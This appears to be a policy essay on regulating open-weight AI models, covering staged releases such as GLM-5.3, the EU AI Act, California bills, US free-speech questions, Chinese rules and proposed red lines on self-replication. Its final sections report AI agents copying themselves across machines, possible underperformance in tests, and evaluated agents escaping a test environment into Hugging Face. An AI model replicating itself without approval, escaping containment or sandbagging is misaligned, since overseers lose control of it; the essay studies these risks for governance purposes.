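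OpenAI set the precedent for staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights. The company feared that people would use the model to produce fake news and spam, so it first published only a version with 124 million weights. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Each stage gave OpenAI some experience with a weaker model before it decided on another release it could not undo. But in August, two graduate students published their own replica of the full-size model, so OpenAI's decision to release the original mattered less than its initial decision to withhold it.

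Zhipu staged the release of GLM-5.3 by giving some users access before others. On August 14, 2026, it announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that selected security partners got access in controlled environments. Zhipu had reason for concern because, in its own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can attack hardened software, while its predecessor scored 24.4 percent.

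The framework that Zhipu co-wrote uses this release as a model for others. According to the framework, vetted partners evaluated GLM-5.3 first, wider access followed, and the weights were released last, after the evaluations were complete. However, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists paid subscriptions and an API as already available two weeks before the weights were due. So either the partners finished testing before the announcement, or paying customers had access during the tests. Giving customers hosted access during the tests would be defensible, since Zhipu could still have withdrawn the model, but it would be less cautious than the sequence the framework describes.

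Zhipu acknowledged in August that it would have no control over how people used or modified GLM-5.3 after publication. By early September, the model's Hugging Face page showed 410,074 downloads in a month. Other people had already posted 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned ones.

The licence does little to restore control. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, it lets anyone run and modify the model, but a business that hosts models for others and has more than $10 billion in annual revenue, including its affiliates' revenue, must pass a Zhipu security review before using it commercially. That requirement covers a handful of cloud companies, which already have security teams and reputations to protect, but not a criminal who runs the model on rented chips.

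GPT-2's staged release took nine months, while that of the far more dangerous GLM-5.3 took two weeks. Two weeks may be enough for partners to find serious problems, but few organisations can install fixes that fast. Zhipu also doesn't seem to have announced in advance what result would have made it keep the weights private. Without such a condition, a staged release can end in publication regardless of what partners find.

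### European duties for open models

The European Union's AI Act is the main binding law that applies to open-weight models before publication. It exempts most of them from some paperwork, but not those that pose "systemic risk". The law presumes this risk in any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, test it against attacks, reduce the risks, secure the weights and report serious incidents. These duties can begin before the model is finished, because the threshold is based on the amount of computation used in training.

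Counting operations is simple, but it can miss dangerous models. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per token for each weight the model uses. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights but uses only 40 billion of them for any one token. At that size, a developer would reach the limit after

10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 4 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 42 trillion tokens.

Alibaba reported using 36 trillion tokens to train its Qwen3 models in 2025. A model similar to GLM-5.3 could therefore be above or below the limit. The Commission can designate a model below the limit, but it would have to learn of the danger and act before the developer published the model.

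The law handles later changes to a model less well. Someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties if the change significantly alters its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests checking whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Removing safeguards takes far less computing than that. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment that undid the safety training of a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights for under $200. Under the guidelines, someone who makes a model dangerous may therefore have no duties to the regulator, which makes the original developer's duties before publication more important.

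Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, though a recall of published weights would not reach private copies. The Commission would find it harder to collect a fine from a company with no assets in Europe.

### Shutdown rules and free speech in the United States

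In 2024, California came close to requiring an off switch for large AI models. Senate Bill 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to build the ability to carry out a "full shutdown". An early version of the bill defined that term broadly enough to include copies held by other people. Developers of open models objected that they could never comply, and legislators narrowed the duty to models and derivatives that the developer still controlled.

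The change made the bill workable, but it also ended the duty once a model was published, when a shutdown becomes impossible. A separate provision partly filled the gap by forbidding developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, including through modified versions. Together, the two provisions resembled the combination of rules recommended earlier, which requires a means of reversal where reversal is possible and sets stricter requirements before release where it isn't. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost and ignored whether people used them in risky settings.

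SB 53, which California passed a year later, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law does not require a shutdown ability or permission to publish. Williams and Freund point out that company policies like Anthropic's served as a foundation for this law and for the European one. The laws now influence company documents too. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets both sets of requirements. This document explains that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework goes beyond the law in places and may define catastrophic risk differently. The promise to halt development at the Critical level is in the Preparedness Framework, so it is uncertain how far a regulator could hold OpenAI to it.

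In 2024, a US Commerce Department agency concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended building the capacity to monitor them and act later. By August 2026, according to Axios, the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open weights.

The power it used for the June shutdown would be hard to use on published weights, because American export controls generally don't apply to technology that is already public. The short-lived rule of January 2025 required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models but also exempted published weights. A developer could therefore have avoided the controls by publishing its weights, which is harder to reverse.

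A restriction would have to apply before publication to be useful, and it might then conflict with the First Amendment. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued for the right to publish encryption code without an export licence. An appeals panel agreed in 1999 that such code was speech and that the licensing scheme was unconstitutional. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before the court ruled again. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the Constitution protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

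Weights have a weaker claim to protection as speech, because nobody can read billions of numbers as an argument. Their publishers can answer that scientists study them and that publishing them is part of reporting research. The Supreme Court has not settled the question. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but let the government restrict it because of what the program did. On that reasoning, a short mandatory delay in releasing models with a demonstrated danger would have a better chance in court than a general requirement to get a licence before publishing weights.

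In 1979 the US government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Judge Robert Warren recognised that blocking the article by mistake would seriously infringe press freedom, but he blocked it because he thought that allowing an irreversible publication by mistake could contribute to nuclear war. A defender of precaution would reason in much the same way. The order failed because of the replaceability problem, as a newspaper published similar information about six months later and the government dropped the case.

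### China's unsettled position

Most of the companies that publish the strongest open weights are Chinese, so Chinese law may matter more than American or European law. China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but they don't clearly cover a company that uploads weights to a foreign website.

In its *AI Safety Governance Framework*, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, asks developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, specify prohibited uses, and tell people who download a model about its risks. The committee issued a third version in September 2026. The framework guides companies and officials but doesn't stop anyone from publishing.

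The Chinese government has reasons to encourage open models and reasons to restrict them. Open models have won Chinese companies users around the world, and the government's AI plans promote open source. But the same models can help attack Chinese networks, and officials have reportedly considered limiting foreign access to the most advanced ones. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, the Chinese company Zhipu and 15 other companies pledged not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves, but no government can enforce the pledge.

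### Self-replication and the proposed red lines

Anthropic and OpenAI once considered self-replication dangerous enough to list separately in their thresholds. Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, made the ability to replicate and adapt autonomously a trigger for stronger safeguards. In October 2024 the company demoted it to a "checkpoint", which meant further tests and faster preparation but no automatic safeguards. Anthropic said it had included the trigger to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the threat, and had since concluded that the capability, at the level it first had in mind, did not require the stronger standard. Air and colleagues note that the rewritten policy of February 2026 dropped replication from those triggers entirely. Version 3.4 has no threshold for it either.

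OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025. It had counted replication as part of "model autonomy", one of the categories it tracked most closely. The new framework made replication a research category, which OpenAI studies without tying safeguards to it. OpenAI said it had not yet worked out well enough how replication would lead to severe harm. Under the framework, replication could return to the tracked categories if that changes.

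Both reasons were plausible at the time, since no model had yet broken into a machine and copied itself there in a single test. Models have done so since, though on deliberately weak targets. The companies' other thresholds cover part of the danger. OpenAI's definition of replication excludes anything that relies on a capability it already tracks, so an agent that spreads by hacking would come under its cybersecurity thresholds. Anthropic's sabotage threshold might apply to an agent that hid copies of itself from its developer. But these policies govern models that the two companies mostly host and can switch off. The framework written for open weights, where copies would be hardest to stop, sets no separate threshold for replication.

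Scientists and public figures have asked governments for a firmer rule. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which named self-replication as one possible prohibition and asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. Governments had not reached such an agreement by early December.

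The proposals need to define more clearly what they would forbid. Companies start new copies of their models all day to handle more users, and an AI agent that manages servers might do this routinely. Human approval is also ambiguous. Palisade's agent spread across four machines after one instruction from a researcher. That instruction could be read as approving every copy or only the first. In Palisade's tests, Claude installed a Qwen model rather than itself. The Beijing wording also covers new systems of similar or greater ability, so an agent that spread a weaker model might not violate it.

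A ban on the ability to self-copy would also be very hard to verify. Whether a model succeeds depends on how well defended the target machine is, and a model might do worse in a test than it could outside one. Fine-tuning could add the ability after inspectors had left. Downloadable models can already copy themselves onto poorly defended machines, so the ban would be broken the day it took effect, and there would be no way to comply.

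Banning unauthorized self-copying would be more practical. Governments could forbid people from letting an agent install working copies of a model on computers whose owners haven't agreed, and require researchers to test replication only on isolated networks. Many countries already outlaw such unauthorized installation. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a worm that spread much faster than he had intended and disabled thousands of computers. An American appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991, ruling that prosecutors had to prove he meant to access the computers without permission but not that he meant to do damage.

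That conviction came more than a year after the worm had spread. An international agreement could add duties that apply sooner, such as letting inspectors check developers' test networks, reporting an escape within hours, and helping other countries find the copies. It wouldn't deter someone already breaking the law, but it would deal with accidents at the laboratories most likely to have them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face.
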